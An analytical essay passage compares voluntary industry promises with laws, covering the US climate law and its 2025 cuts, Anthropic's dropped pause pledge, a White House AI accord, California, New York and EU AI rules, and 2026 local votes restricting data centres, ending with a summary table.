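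The main American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, is a poor example for campaigners who put law first and argue that laws last longer than promises. Congress passed it in August 2022, thirteen years after the House passed its cap-and-trade bill. The act gave large tax credits to people who bought electric cars and to companies that built wind farms, solar plants and battery factories, but it set no limit on emissions. Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50-50 tie in the Senate to pass it.

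In July 2025 President Trump signed a law that took much of this away. The Senate had again split 50 to 50, and this time Vice President JD Vance broke the tie. The credit of up to $7,500 for a new electric car ended that September. Wind and solar projects could still qualify for credits if developers started building within a year or had them running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture lasted longer, though with new restrictions.

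The electric car credit lasted about three years in its new form, less time than the banks' climate alliance. Factories built with help from the credits may keep running, just as the forest that the soy moratorium saved did not disappear when the traders left. But a law that passes by one vote is vulnerable to the next election, and a government looking for money can easily cut tax credits.

The House version of the 2025 bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed that part by 99 votes to 1.

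### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Few other promises in the industry would have required a company to give up as much. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

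As the example of the five developers shows, the new condition makes sense for Anthropic, but it also makes the company least likely to stop when the race is closest and the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic delayed its next flagship model by at least six weeks that November, so it may still slow down without having promised to, but outsiders can't count on it.

On 29 September 2026, seven months after Anthropic withdrew its own promise, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint accord with Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". On the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

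The accord has the features that should make pre-emption most likely. Nearly all the leading American developers joined, their promises were modest, and the president who endorsed them opposes binding rules. But OpenAI had called for compulsory national rules three weeks earlier, partly because of pressure from its staff, so not every company that signed wanted to avoid a law. Nobody has published an experiment on whether the accord made Americans less interested in a law.

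### What AI laws require

California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest rules require developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation.

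The California law shows how company promises can both prepare the way for a law and limit it. Several developers had already written safety plans voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. But the law mostly requires companies to write their own rules and follow them, and a company can weaken its plan as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In 2024 the governor had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

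From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and bars them from using it in ways that discriminate.

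The EU has stronger powers. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe and can fine it up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

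Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, so a $1 million fine would equal about 12 minutes of revenue. At that rate of revenue, the largest European fine would be about $1.3 billion. None of these laws stops a company from training a more powerful model. Trump has told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of the American laws may not survive.

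### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures and reports that voters chose new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected a proposal to require public hearings for very large projects. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) gives a national total of 47 measures.

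The margins in these votes were often wide. Urbana and Hubbard, two Ohio cities, banned data centres with 76 and 77 percent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, passed a ban by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data centre a year earlier. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that residents rather than officials proposed more than half of the measures, and cites a campaign group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent them by about 100 to 1.

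Mother Jones also exaggerates by describing every successful measure as a ban or a halt to planned projects. Many apply only to sites that draw more than a set amount of power, typically 25 megawatts, or last for a limited time, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that chose outright bans. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

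These votes restricted building in particular places more firmly than any campaign against AI investors or cloud companies has restricted AI developers, because a town can ban data centres without the developer's agreement. Pension officials could not delay Anthropic's share sale, and no cloud partner has refused to supply a frontier developer over safety.

The effect on total computing is probably small so far, because developers can build elsewhere. If a town turns away a data centre and the developer opens it in another county six months later, the industry loses about 3 percent of the computing the centre would have done over 15 years. Companies that already own data centres may even benefit. National Law Review notes that new limits reduce competition for existing sites, which could then charge higher rents.

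Leakage would be harder if whole states acted. Campaigners in Ohio want a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts, and the largest AI sites use many times that. In Texas, the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). But most of these voters were worried about electricity bills, water and farmland. A developer might win many of them over by paying for its own power and using less water, without making its models any less powerful.

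After the election, an industry group called Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge on openness, community investment and avoiding strain on local power and water supplies. In Egorov and Harstad's model, companies make such promises when they fear regulation. The pledge will have served the industry's interests if it persuades Ohioans that the state amendment is unnecessary.

### Speed, penalties and survival

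The table compares some of the main gains from both routes as of December 2026.

| Gain | Firms bound | Penalty | Time taken | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise: soy moratorium | Traders buying about 90% of the Amazon's soy | None for traders; farmers lost buyers | Under four months after Greenpeace's report | Mostly not; the main traders left in January 2026 |
| Promise: Google's ban on AI for weapons | Google | None | A few months of staff protest | No; deleted in February 2025 |
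| Promise: Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic | None | The company's own policy | No; dropped in February 2026 |
| Promise: White House accord | Six companies | None | Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack | Yes |
| Law: EU deforestation regulation | Everyone selling the listed goods in the EU | Fines; Ireland proposes up to €10 million or 4% of EU revenue | 17 years after the soy moratorium, plus three and a half to apply | Yes, but delayed and without leather |
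| Law: US climate law | None; it paid firms to change | None | 13 years after the House's climate bill | Partly; cut back in July 2025 |
| Law: California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers, with stricter duties for large ones | Up to $1 million per violation | A year after the veto of a stricter bill | Yes |
| Law: EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers offering them in the EU | Up to 3% of world revenue or €15 million | Five years from proposal to enforcement | Yes |
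| Law: local data centre measures | Developers in about 40 places | No permission to build | About a year in Piqua | Yes; some are temporary |

The AI laws and ballot measures are too new to show much about how long laws last. Of the gains that have had time to fail, the soy moratorium lasted longest, at more than 19 years, although no court could force the traders to keep it. It lasted while their customers cared and the government tolerated it. Mato Grosso, like the American states that threatened banks over their climate alliance, showed that a hostile government can end a promise without repealing a law, by making the promise expensive to keep.
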